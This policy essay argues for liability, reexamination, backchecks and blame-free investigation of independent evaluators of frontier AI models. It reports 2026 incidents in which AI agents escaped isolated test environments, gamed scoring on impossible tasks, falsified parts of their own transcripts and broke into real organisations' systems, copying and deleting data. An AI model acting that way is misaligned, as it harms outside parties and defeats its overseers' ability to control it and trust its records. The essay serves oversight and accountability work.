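The Joint Authorities Technical Review wanted Boeing's representatives to be able to talk to FAA experts directly, without fear of reprisal. Embedded evaluators need the same freedom to contact their own organisation and any regulator with a legal role. The developer's employees need it even more, because they know the most and their careers depend on the company. Requiring them to report each conversation with an evaluator to a manager would discourage the most important conversations.

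Protection might not have been enough at Boeing. The representatives who knew about the ten-second test don't seem to have had a clear duty to report it, and the House Committee accepted that staying silent did not break the rules in every case it documented. An embedded evaluator should therefore have to report evidence against a safety claim, even evidence from outside the project they came to work on. A contract that lets the developer withhold such evidence from the regulator would defeat the purpose of this duty, but the developer could reasonably withhold it from the public if it would help an attacker.

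Evaluators also need protection from their own managers, as the 787 case illustrates. If a senior person overrules a specialist who thinks a model is unsafe, the report should include the specialist's view and the reason for rejecting it. This would take very little work and would help a later investigator work out who made the decision.

### Re-examining a model after it changes

MCAS became much more powerful without becoming a new system, and nobody repeated the full analysis. The same can happen with AI. An evaluator might test an AI agent that can read a company's files but can't alter them. If the developer later lets the agent run commands on the company's servers, its mistakes could do far more damage, even though the model is the same. The original evaluation would provide little evidence about whether the new arrangement was safe.

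A developer shouldn't be the only judge of whether a change matters. The evaluator and developer could agree beforehand on changes that always require reassessment, such as further training, weaker safeguards, new tools, or permission to act without human approval. This list would also make it harder for an IVO to avoid the FRONTIER Act's seven-day reporting deadline by delaying a reassessment.

Small changes can also add up. If each update to a model has an independent 2% chance of breaking an important safeguard, the chance that at least one of 20 will do so is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA's rule for modified aircraft handled individual changes well but did not adequately address their cumulative effects. Because a full examination after every update would be impractical, an evaluator could automatically rerun a fixed set of tests each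 time and repeat the full examination at regular intervals.

Of these three reforms, re-examination is probably the easiest to enforce. A change to a model or its permissions usually leaves a record, so an auditor can check whether the developer reported it. Disclosure would do more to improve an evaluator's judgment, but it depends heavily on people inside the company who are willing to talk, because a result mentioned only in a meeting may leave no record.

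## Does the threat of damages improve certification or drive certifiers away?

An evaluator that might owe damages for a wrong approval has a reason to test more carefully and to press the developer for evidence it hasn't shared. But it can also protect itself without learning anything more about the model, by hedging its findings, charging more or refusing to certify. Supporters of gatekeeper liability expect mainly more careful testing, while supporters of immunity expect these defensive responses.

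The effect of threatening damages depends heavily on who sues. Investors often sue rating agencies over ratings that were too high, but hardly anyone sues over ratings that were too low. An agency can therefore reduce its risk of being sued by lowering all its ratings, whatever it knows about the borrowers.

An AI evaluator could do the same. Suppose it examines 100 models, 10 of them unsafe, and flags 8 of the unsafe models and 9 of the safe ones. Fear of lawsuits then leads it to flag 9 unsafe models and 45 safe ones. It catches one more unsafe model, but the share of its alarms that are correct falls from 47% to 17%. If each needless delay costs $400 million, the 36 extra false alarms cost $14.4 billion. Preventing one very large disaster could still be worth that much, as long as developers and officials keep taking the alarms seriously, which they may not do when five out of six are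 false.

### The rating agencies' refusal

The prediction that liability would drive certifiers away was tested in practice in 2010. Since the 1980s, companies selling securities to the public had been able to quote a credit rating in their offering documents without making the rating agency liable for it. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the financial crisis, ended this exemption. A company now needed the agency's consent to quote its rating, and an agency that consented would be liable as an expert, as accountants already were. If the rating was misleading, investors could recover damages from the agency unless it proved that it had investigated reasonably.

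S&P, Moody's, Fitch and a smaller agency, DBRS, refused to consent. This caused a crisis in asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from a pool of loans, such as car loans. If the sale of such a bond depended on a rating, another rule required the documents to disclose the rating, so issuers could neither quote it without consent nor leave it out. American Banker's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market* describes how this derailed a $1.08 billion sale by Ford's finance company.

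The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) backed down on July 22, the day the change took effect. In her *Statement Regarding the Registered Asset-Backed Securities Market*, Cross (2010), a senior SEC official, said issuers could omit the ratings for six months. Ford then increased its offering to $1.387 billion and sold it on better terms than it first indicated, according to American Banker's *Ford Prices ABS Amid Uncertainty*. The agencies were still refusing in November, and the SEC's *Ford Motor Credit Company LLC* (2010) extended the waiver "pending further notice". More than eleven years later, Americans for Financial Reform's *Letter Calling on the SEC to Rescind the 2010 Ford Motor Credit* (2022) asked the SEC to end the waiver, which was still in effect.

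The agencies kept rating bonds but refused to let their ratings appear in a document that would have made them liable. Opponents of liability can fairly cite this as a case of exit, though a limited one. The part of the market that stalled was small, since few issuers were using it at the time, and Cross thought the change had not meaningfully affected ordinary corporate bonds.

The SEC also granted the waiver before anyone could learn how long the agencies would hold out. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office objected that the waiver undermined Congress's intent. According to Hamilton (2011), the office thought the SEC could have recognised new agencies that were willing to accept liability. Perhaps none would have come forward, but one of the large agencies might have changed its mind after losing a few weeks of fees.

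AI evaluators could win a similar stand-off more easily. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers don't have to retain an IVO until the government has licensed one that can take them on. If Congress removed the immunity and evaluators refused to apply for licences in response, the requirement would never take effect. Ford needed the ratings dispute settled to sell its bonds, but a developer could keep releasing models without an IVO and might be glad not to need one.

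### Whether the ratings improved

Other parts of the Dodd-Frank Act did expose the agencies to more liability. Investors who sued for fraud could now show that an agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate, instead of having to show that it knew a rating was false or recklessly disregarded its accuracy. The SEC also gained the power to stop an agency from rating a class of securities if its ratings were inaccurate.

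*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) compared ratings of American corporate bonds before and after the act, adjusting for differences in the companies' finances. It covered 26,625 ratings between January 2006 and May 2012 and excluded financial companies. After the act, the odds that a bond was rated below investment grade, the minimum that many investors accept, were 1.19 times as high. The odds of a "false warning", meaning a rating below investment grade on a bond that didn't default within a year, were 1.84 times as high.

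Investors also reacted less to downgrades. Bond prices fell by an average of 1.02% around a downgrade before the act and 0.65% after it. The fall in share prices shrank from 2.46% to 1.25%, although that difference was less statistically certain. Reactions to upgrades didn't change significantly. Dimitrov and colleagues conclude that the agencies lowered ratings to protect their reputations, and that investors noticed and gave downgrades less weight.

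Their best evidence comes from comparing industries. Where Fitch, the third-largest agency, had a small share of the market, Moody's and S&P had more future business to protect. In those industries, the odds of a false warning rose to about 8 times their earlier level, compared with 1.35 times elsewhere. Ratings had also become stricter after the 2001 recession, but without this difference between industries, so ordinary caution after a recession doesn't easily explain the result.

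However, no bond in the sample defaulted within a year of receiving an investment-grade rating, so there were no missed failures for liability to prevent. The study could therefore detect an increase in false warnings but not the main benefit of caution. Almost every low rating also counts as a false warning, because even weak companies rarely default within a year. By this definition, 45% of all ratings before the act were false warnings. The share fell to 39% afterwards as companies' finances recovered, and the increase the study reports appears only after statistical adjustments.

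*The Rules of the Rating Game* (Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, 2015) studied about 6,500 rating changes between 2003 and 2014 and got a different answer for non-financial companies.

| Study and type of bond | Fall in price around a downgrade, before | After the act |
|---|---|---|
| Dimitrov and colleagues, non-financial | 1.02% | 0.65% |
| Jankowitsch and colleagues, non-financial | 0.70% | 1.10% |
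| Jankowitsch and colleagues, financial | 0.45% | 0.24% |

The choice of baseline probably explains much of the disagreement. Dimitrov and colleagues' "before" period includes the financial crisis, when, according to Jankowitsch and colleagues, prices reacted most strongly to downgrades. Jankowitsch and colleagues used the years before the crisis and followed bonds for longer after the act. Their results for financial companies are less encouraging for AI, because these companies are harder to assess and their downgrades became less informative. If liability improves certification only where good information is easy to get, it may do little for frontier models.

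The best evidence that liability made rating agencies more careful comes from their upgrades. *The Effect of Changes in Legal Liability on Credit Rating Agencies’ Reliance* (2022) found that after the act, agencies waited for more quarters of good accounts before upgrading a company, and those upgrades were less likely to end in a reversal or a default. The agencies became more demanding mainly in industries with a high risk of lawsuits, as one would expect if liability was the cause. Approving an AI model is more like upgrading a company than downgrading it, since both are favorable judgments that people may later regret relying on.

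None of these studies can fully separate the effect of liability from the rest of the act. In October 2010, for example, the agencies lost an exemption that had let companies share nonpublic information with them. Having less of this information could make their downgrades less informative even if no agency feared a lawsuit. But CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Dodd-Frank’s Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating* (2017) reports that the agencies argued the change would have little effect.

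Still, the studies agree that favorable ratings became harder to get after the Dodd-Frank Act, which harms the companies being rated. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) found that companies with low ratings borrowed and invested less after the act than similar companies with no rating.

### The end of Arthur Andersen

A criminal charge can drive a certifier out of business faster than a claim for damages. In March 2002 the Department of Justice indicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen for obstructing justice by destroying documents about its client Enron, and a jury convicted it in June. Partners, staff and clients left in large numbers, according to *Audits of Public Companies* (2008), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO. The firm dissolved in 2002. It had employed about 85,000 people, most of whom had nothing to do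 with Enron.

In May 2005 the Supreme Court reversed the conviction. The Congressional Research Service's *Jury Instructions* (2005) explains that the trial judge had let jurors convict without finding that anyone at the firm knew they were doing wrong. The reversal came too late to save Andersen. The charge concerned the destruction of evidence, so no court in that case had decided whether the firm audited Enron carelessly.

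Andersen's collapse reduced the number of large accounting firms from five to four, which made it riskier to destroy another. GAO found in 2003 that the remaining four audited companies that made 99% of all public company sales. In a later GAO survey, 82% of the largest companies said they had three or fewer firms to choose from.

In 2005, KPMG admitted to promoting illegal tax shelters. Prosecutors agreed to defer the criminal charge if KPMG met conditions that included paying $456 million, according to the IRS's *KPMG to Pay $456 Million for Criminal Violations*. They dropped the charge in January 2007 but continued to pursue 16 former partners for allegedly helping clients cheat the government of $2.5 billion, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. drops criminal case against KPMG* reported.

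The shortage of auditors may have saved KPMG, but this is hard to prove. The Department of Justice declined to tell GAO whether it had considered the consequences of losing the firm, and prosecutors were also becoming more lenient towards other large companies. *Deferred Prosecution Agreements*, an article by the law firm Caplin & Drysdale, counts 23 such agreements with major corporations from 2002 to 2005, compared with 11 in the previous ten years.

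Threatening the leading AI evaluators convincingly would be even harder. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a government that put it out of business would lose an outside check on both companies. A ban on one responsible manager is a more believable threat, because the organisation could survive it.

### What auditors do when their liability changes

Smaller changes in the law provide better evidence. In 1995 Congress made it harder for American investors to sue auditors and limited most auditors to paying their own share of the damages. In *Bankruptcies, Audit Reports, and the Reform Act* (2001), Marshall Geiger and K. Raghunandan found that after the law passed, auditors were less likely to have warned about companies that went bankrupt. The study of corporate bonds couldn't measure missed failures like these. The economy also changed in those years, but the result is still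 a reason to keep some liability.

A study of British audit firms suggests that auditors can safely have some protection from liability. Since 2001, these firms have been able to become limited liability partnerships, which protect a partner's home and savings from claims over a colleague's mistake. *The Consequences of Protecting Audit Partners' Personal Assets from the Threat of Liability* (Clive Lennox and Bing Li, 2012) found no evidence that audits got worse after firms made the change. But the firms could still lose everything they owned, so this is weak evidence for immunity.

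Much less direct evidence exists on caps. GAO collected opinions but had no measurements. Supporters said caps would make insurance easier to buy and prevent one judgment from destroying another large firm. Former regulators and an investor representative worried that caps would make auditors careless. Germany has tried to deal with both concerns. In 2021, a year after Wirecard collapsed, it raised the limit on what a listed company can claim from its auditor for ordinary negligence from €4 million to €16 million, and removed it for gross negligence.

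Medicine provides clearer numbers. American soldiers generally can't sue military doctors for negligence, but their families can. In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber estimated that this immunity reduced hospital spending by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. In *Does Malpractice Liability Keep the Doctor Away?* (2007), David Matsa found that caps on malpractice damages had no effect on the number of doctors available to the average American, but increased the supply of specialists in the most rural areas by 10% to 12%. AI evaluation is more like medicine in those rural areas, where losing one specialist can leave nobody to do the work. But unlike doctors, who see what happens to their patients, an evaluator could be careless for years without learning the consequences.

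Legislators could also make the person in charge sign the report, as the FRONTIER Act and the Illinois law do. Britain has required audit partners to sign in their own names since 2009. Joseph Carcello and Chan Li (2013) found that audits then improved on several measures and became more expensive. But a study of a similar Dutch rule found no improvement, and neither did an early study of an American rule that made firms name the partner. A signature by itself probably doesn't make people much more careful, but it is still worth requiring because it helps investigators find out who made a decision.

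### How few evaluators there are to lose

Perhaps a dozen organisations in the world can do part of a frontier evaluation, and fewer could judge a developer's precautions as a whole. They are OpenAI's four private evaluators, the British and American government institutes, and a few specialists that test for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons. The embedded teams from METR and Apollo have six people each, while the four largest accounting firms each employ tens of thousands.

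New evaluators will have trouble proving they are competent. In a letter opposing California's SB 813, the Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, complained that the bill required no minimum experience or record of comparable work. The complaint is reasonable, even though the group has an interest in avoiding audits. However, a strict requirement might exclude nearly all evaluators except those developers already use.

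It is unclear whether these organisations could insure themselves. None of the four private evaluators appears to have published what professional insurance it carries. An insurer would have almost no past claims against AI evaluators to base a price on. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors could face liability out of proportion to their fees and might sensibly turn down the riskiest systems, where outside scrutiny is most valuable. METR and Transluce take no fee for their assessments, so they can't charge more when the risk is higher.

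Unlimited liability could also drive away the evaluators most able to pay damages. Suppose an audit earns a profit of $100,000 and carries a 0.1% chance that a court will order the auditor to pay $1 billion. An evaluator with only $20 million in assets has an expected loss of $20,000, so it takes the job. A large accounting firm that could pay the full $1 billion has an expected loss of $1 million, so it refuses unless the client pays at least $900,000 more. The work therefore goes to the evaluator that could pay only 2% of the damages. A $20 million cap on liability would give both the same expected loss, and if the law also required insurance up to that amount, evaluators with few assets couldn't undercut the others by having less to lose.

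But a shortage of staff may limit the supply of evaluators more than liability does. GAO found that 61% of midsize and smaller accounting firms thought limits on lawsuits would help them at least somewhat to win more public companies as clients, but the obstacle to expansion they mentioned most often was finding staff. AI evaluators also compete for staff with developers that can usually pay far more. Immunity might keep existing evaluators in the market, but it wouldn't create many new ones.

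### What each design leaves an evaluator to fear

| Design | What a careless evaluator has to fear | What a careful evaluator has to fear | What victims can get from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped liability | Damages up to the cap | A lawsuit over an honest mistake, but not ruin if it has enough insurance | Compensation up to the cap |
| Liability for gross negligence only | Damages up to all its assets, if it was extremely careless | The cost of defending itself | Nothing for ordinary carelessness |
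| Penalties paid to the state | A fine or ban, even if nobody was hurt | A mistaken or hostile regulator | Nothing |
| Full immunity | Loss of reputation, access or licence | The same, but no lawsuits | Nothing |

The evidence favours combining lawsuits with regulation. Victims should be able to sue an evaluator for gross negligence, with damages capped at the amount of insurance the law requires it to carry. A regulator should deal with ordinary carelessness through fines and suspensions. Evaluators would have more to fear than under the FRONTIER Act's immunity, but a competent evaluator would not risk going out of business with each report.

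If damages were capped at an amount small evaluators can afford, evaluators would have too little reason to run expensive extra tests, just as a judgment-proof evaluator skips them because it can't lose more than it owns. Most of the pressure to be careful would have to come from the regulator, which could penalise unfounded alarms as well as unfounded approvals so that evaluators couldn't protect themselves just by flagging everything. Victims' lawsuits would matter mainly when the regulator had failed to act.

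Evaluators need more protection from developers than from victims. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that sues an auditor because an honest report caused a backlash or lowered the company's share price. Developers have contracts, lawyers and money, while most victims would struggle to prove even that the evaluator owed them a duty. If only developers can sue successfully, liability will make evaluators more lenient, the opposite of its effect on rating agencies. A law should therefore bar developers from suing over any finding that an evaluator reached in good faith.

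The evidence that liability drives certifiers away probably applies to AI better than the evidence on whether it improves their work. Moody's and S&P refused to accept liability even though ratings were their main business, and a nonprofit that earns nothing from an assessment would find it easier to refuse. The studies of quality come from professions with thousands of practitioners and frequent, visible failures, and their findings conflict even there. A legislature could start by asking insurers what cover they would sell to an evaluator and at what price, then cap damages at an amount that several evaluators could insure against and raise the cap as the market grows. If no insurer would offer meaningful cover even for gross negligence, the state could provide it for a fee, which would keep evaluators in the market without taking away victims' right to sue.

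## Could a wrong approval of an AI model be traced to its evaluator?

Before a court can award damages against an evaluator or a regulator can suspend it, someone has to show that the evaluator did its work badly and wasn't just unlucky. The simplest approach is to count how many of the models it approved later failed.

### Judging evaluators by their results

Suppose that 1% of the models a good evaluator approves later fail, compared with 5% for a poor one, and that every failure is discovered. The chance that none of *n* approved models fails is then 0.99ⁿ for the good evaluator and 0.95ⁿ for the poor one.

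| Approvals | Good evaluator has no failures | Poor evaluator has no failures | Time needed at METR's average pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 86% | 46% | 3.5 years |
| 30 | 74% | 21% | 7 years |
| 60 | 55% | 5% | 14 years |

The last column uses METR's fifteen model evaluation reports since March 2023, none of which was an approval. METR has sped up, with three summaries on Anthropic's Mythos models between June and November 2026. But even at six approvals a year, an evaluator would need ten years to reach 60, and many of the people who did the early work would have left by then.

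A failure is more informative than a clean record, because an approved model is five times as likely to fail if its evaluator is poor. Acting on the first failure would still punish many good evaluators. If ten evaluators, two of them poor, each approved 30 models, an average of 2.1 of the eight good evaluators and 1.6 of the two poor ones would have at least one failure. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO can lose its licence over one failed model, which could close more good evaluators than poor ones. Waiting for a second failure within 60 approvals would catch 81% of poor evaluators and only 12% of good ones, but it would take a decade or more.

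Counting failures is therefore too slow, so someone has to examine each one to find out whether the evaluator should have prevented it. The incidents of 2026 give some idea of how hard that would be.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype it didn't intend to release. It had switched off some of their usual safeguards to see what they could do. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, AI agents running on these models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. OpenAI connected the breach to its own agents on July 20 and disclosed it the next day.

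Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, although OpenAI had intended to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the scoring system.

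In hindsight, the cheating that METR found when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June looks like a warning. But METR was testing whether the model could automate AI research, and didn't approve it or assess OpenAI's containment. It isn't clear whether any outsider had examined the prototype, which was responsible for much of the attack.

OpenAI had its own earlier warnings. Agents had begun leaving one another messages in May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 5 responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI shut it down, made some fixes and resumed its hacking tests on July 7, the day before the events that led to the breach.

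The breach therefore involved bad behaviour by the models, faulty tasks, weak containment and a slow response to alerts. An evaluator could have correctly judged in June that GPT-5.6 Sol was safe for the public to use, with its safeguards on, and the breach would still have happened.

### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, covers four cases in which Claude models entered real systems during hacking exercises.

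| Model | What it did | What outsiders reported about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in January | Broke into other organisations' systems after failing to abort its task | In March, METR doubted that Anthropic's alignment assessment of Opus 4.6 was sensitive enough |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Unclear |
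| Internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real | Unclear |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | In June, METR thought it was probably unable to fully automate research, but wanted more time and information |

The same outside partner had built all four tests. In its first account, in July, Anthropic identified the partner as Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. As in OpenAI's tests, the models ran without the safeguards that customers get.

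In July, Anthropic described the incidents it had found by then as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had decided this description was too generous, because the models had disregarded evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

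The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* instead calls this "a problem in the evaluation supply chain". Both explanations are probably right. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, and a more cautious model might not have attacked anyone even with internet access. A court could therefore find that each failure was necessary for the harm, and Anthropic and its partner could then dispute how much responsibility each bears.

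Anthropic's own audits before release had not revealed misbehaviour this serious. METR (2026) came closest to predicting the problem, writing in its March review that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results of the alignment assessment. But Anthropic had not yet noticed the January incident in its files, so METR couldn't have taken it into account.

None of these incidents can be traced to a wrong approval, because no outside evaluator had certified any of the models as safe. The evaluators' clearest mistake was in setting up a test. The British institute, AISI, had a similar problem in July, when Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people in nine of 43 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, which was its standard practice at the time. Evaluators who run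 dangerous tests can harm strangers directly, and that harm would be much easier to trace to them than harm from a wrong approval.

METR also agreed to investigate the four incidents for at least eight weeks, but it doesn't appear to have published its findings by early December.

### What breaks the causal chain

Even if an evaluator had signed an approval, the developer might have changed the model before anything went wrong. METR tested an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, and Anthropic released the model in November. If the released version caused a disaster, an evaluator in METR's position could fairly say it had never tested that version.

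Investigators could often tell whether a flaw was present during the evaluation by testing both the saved snapshot and the released model. If the flaw appears in the snapshot, it was there for the evaluator to find. If it appears only in the released model, a later change probably introduced it. Crash investigators can rarely make this kind of comparison, since they can't fly the same aircraft again.

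The evaluator's mistake could also account for only some of the successful attacks. Suppose the snapshot's filters let through 1% of attacks, the evaluator carelessly missed this, and a later update raised the figure to 4%. Three out of four successful attacks would have failed without the update, so a victim who had to prove that the evaluator's mistake probably let a particular attack succeed would lose. A licensing authority could still penalise the evaluator for missing the flaw.

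Changes to the safeguards can matter as much as changes to the model. Anthropic found that the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. If an evaluator approved a model with those filters and specified them in the approval, it wouldn't be responsible for what happened after the developer turned them off.

When criminals misuse a model, investigators may not know which model the criminals used. The developer's logs can help if the criminals used its service, but if the developer published the weights, they could have run a copy on their own computers, leaving the developer no logs. They might also have combined several models, each with a different evaluator.

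Redactions make it hard for outsiders to know what the evaluator warned about. After the Hugging Face breach, members of Congress complained in a letter from Rep. Casar's office that OpenAI had not released the relevant logs. OpenAI also allowed METR and Redwood's published report to include no more than thirty verbatim excerpts of the models' reasoning. Redactions can hurt the evaluator too. If the developer removes a warning, the public may blame the evaluator for missing a flaw it had found.

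A partial remedy is to have someone who has read the full text say whether the redactions are reasonable. METR (2025) did this for an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, and concluded that the redactions were justified on balance and that the public version marked them accurately. If the report is the evaluator's own, a different organisation should check the redactions.

### Backchecks and planted faults

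If a regulator can test evaluators, it doesn't have to wait for disasters to judge their work. Each report contains many findings, so backchecks like those in Gujarat produce evidence much faster than counting approved models that later fail.

For example, a second evaluator might retest ten findings from each report. If a good evaluator gets 2% of findings wrong and a poor one gets 20% wrong, the poor evaluator has a 1% chance of getting through two reports without an error (0.8²⁰), compared with 67% for the good one (0.98²⁰). Retesting findings from two reports would therefore expose a poor evaluator more reliably than judging 60 approvals by their results. The regulator should still allow for a few honest errors, since a third of good evaluators would have at least one.

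Backchecks are better at establishing what a model did than why it did it. Anthropic and AISI (2026) separately analysed the incident in AISI's tests and published their results on the same day. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. But they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. Anyone deciding whether to approve the newer models would need to know which explanation was right.

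Backchecks also require access to the model. In a critical blog post, *METR DFIR Role*, Ottenheimer (2026) complains that METR couldn't use the main model behind the Hugging Face breach, so outsiders had nothing to replay.

Planted faults test whether an evaluator can find problems. A regulator could have a developer train a copy of a model to misbehave in rare circumstances, or weaken one of the copy's filters, and then give the copy to the evaluator without revealing the fault. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether staff notice them.

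If a good evaluator finds 80% of planted faults and a poor one finds 40%, then 88% of good evaluators and only 5% of poor ones would pass a test that requires finding at least seven of ten faults. A regulator could run the test before granting a licence, when an evaluator has no track record.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers planted a fault by training a model to pursue a hidden goal, then asked four teams to find it. Three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while a team with only ordinary access to the model failed. Planted faults can therefore also show when an evaluator misses a problem because it lacks access, not competence. If even the best evaluators miss most planted faults with the access developers give them, nobody should rely on approvals made with that access.

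Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, or at least different, so evaluators could become very good at finding the kinds of faults the regulator usually plants while missing kinds that nobody had thought to plant. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) faces a related difficulty when it uses experience with "adversarially-designed training processes" to argue that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in Anthropic's ordinary models. The regulator should choose the faults itself and keep them secret, because a developer that knew them could tip off an evaluator it wanted to keep using.

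### Keeping the evidence

Backchecks and investigations are possible only if someone keeps the evidence. Anthropic could find a January incident in August because it still had the transcripts. Its first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed some that also had internet access. Anthropic came across those runs while gathering material for METR and found the fourth incident among them. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. The prospect of an outside investigation apparently made Anthropic's search more thorough.

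For each approval, the evaluator or developer should keep:

- an exact copy of the model, its filters and its permissions
- the evaluator's test plan and full results, including failed or abandoned tests
- what the evaluator asked for and what the developer refused
- drafts of the report, with the developer's comments and redactions

The list would help a court separate a careless evaluator from one that never got the access it needed. But the records also have to be trustworthy. Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts from the Hugging Face breach and found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of them. Logs should therefore go somewhere the model can't alter them.

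Small evaluators may not be the safest place to keep copies of unreleased models. Ottenheimer notes that someone stole METR's key for using public models and spent about $600,000 of credits over three weeks before anyone noticed. The developer could instead keep the copy and give a regulator a digital fingerprint of the file, which would reveal any later change.

### Investigation without blame

People who fear a lawsuit have good reason to say little after an accident. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) tries to avoid this problem when it investigates transport accidents. Its investigations have "no adverse parties" and don't determine anyone's liability or blame, according to the regulation in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 49*. The NTSB recommends safety improvements, but it can't impose them or punish anyone for the accident.

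The US National Transportation Safety Board is independent of the FAA, so it can criticise the agency that approved the aircraft. AI has no equivalent investigator yet. METR investigated an incident involving a model it had evaluated two months earlier, and AISI investigated an incident in its own tests. Both may have investigated honestly, but neither could be neutral about its own earlier work.

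Under the statute on govinfo, no part of an NTSB accident report "may be admitted into evidence or used in a civil action for damages". According to the edition of the NTSB's rules that GPO (2011) published, this ban covers the board's report with its findings on probable cause, but not the separate factual reports that its investigators write, so victims can still use some of the facts.

People can get this distinction wrong. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter company's case in which a judge excluded an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it, although the other side had argued that factual information from an investigation was admissible.

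AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, points out that manufacturers usually take part in an accident investigation and comment on the final report, while pilots and their families rarely see the evidence until the investigation ends. An AI investigator that copied this arrangement would let the developer and probably the evaluator help explain the accident, while victims would usually have to wait until the end to see the evidence.

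Excluding the conclusions would probably do more damage in AI than it does in aviation. The family of someone killed in a plane crash can hire one of many independent engineers to interpret the wreckage, but far fewer independent experts can interpret thousands of transcripts from a frontier model.

### Candour and blame

Several people have called for an official AI investigator since the Hugging Face breach. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reports a proposal by two authors from the Institute for Law & AI for a federal agency, modelled on the NTSB, that could compel companies to hand over evidence. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, Toh (2026) wants the government to look for systemic failures that regulation could fix.

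Others are more interested in who was at fault. Casar's office sent a letter asking about OpenAI's potential negligence and "culpability". *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley wants AI developers to face product-liability standards.

The investigation by METR and Redwood shows how depending on a company's goodwill can limit investigators. They spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates and questions they could cover. Their scope excluded how the agents' behaviour had developed in training and how OpenAI handled the incident. Ottenheimer writes that OpenAI selected the 285 transcripts available on the first two visits. It provided a much larger set for the third, after the investigators pointed out the gaps.

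Wijk and colleagues admit that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgment calls in drafting and redacting the report. They stand by their conclusions. OpenAI shared far more than it had to, and a more hostile inquiry without legal powers might have learned nothing. But an agency that could demand the evidence wouldn't have this worry, because its access wouldn't depend on an invitation.

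With legal powers, the agency would get documents and logs, but not necessarily honest explanations. An engineer who ignored an alert can hand over every message and still claim not to remember why they ignored it. Some protection from blame is useful because the reasons people missed a warning are often what others most need to learn.

A sensible compromise would keep the investigator's conclusions and its interviews with staff out of damages suits, but let victims use the underlying logs, test results and saved models. If these contained trade secrets or dangerous information, a judge could restrict who saw them. The NTSB statute already lets a court release cockpit recordings to the parties under a protective order when they couldn't otherwise get a fair trial.

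Hiding evidence should carry a severe penalty. Anyone who knowingly conceals part of a crashed aircraft faces up to ten years in prison, and deleting the logs of an AI disaster is at least as serious.

The compromise leaves open whether a licensing authority should be allowed to use the investigator's conclusions. The ban in the NTSB statute mentions only suits for damages. If the authority could use the conclusions, it would catch more bad evaluators, but an evaluator that expected to lose its licence would be almost as guarded as one that expected a lawsuit.

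American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a programme run by NASA can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. A similar rule could protect an evaluator that found a flaw in its own test and reported it before anyone was hurt, but not one that found the flaw and kept quiet.
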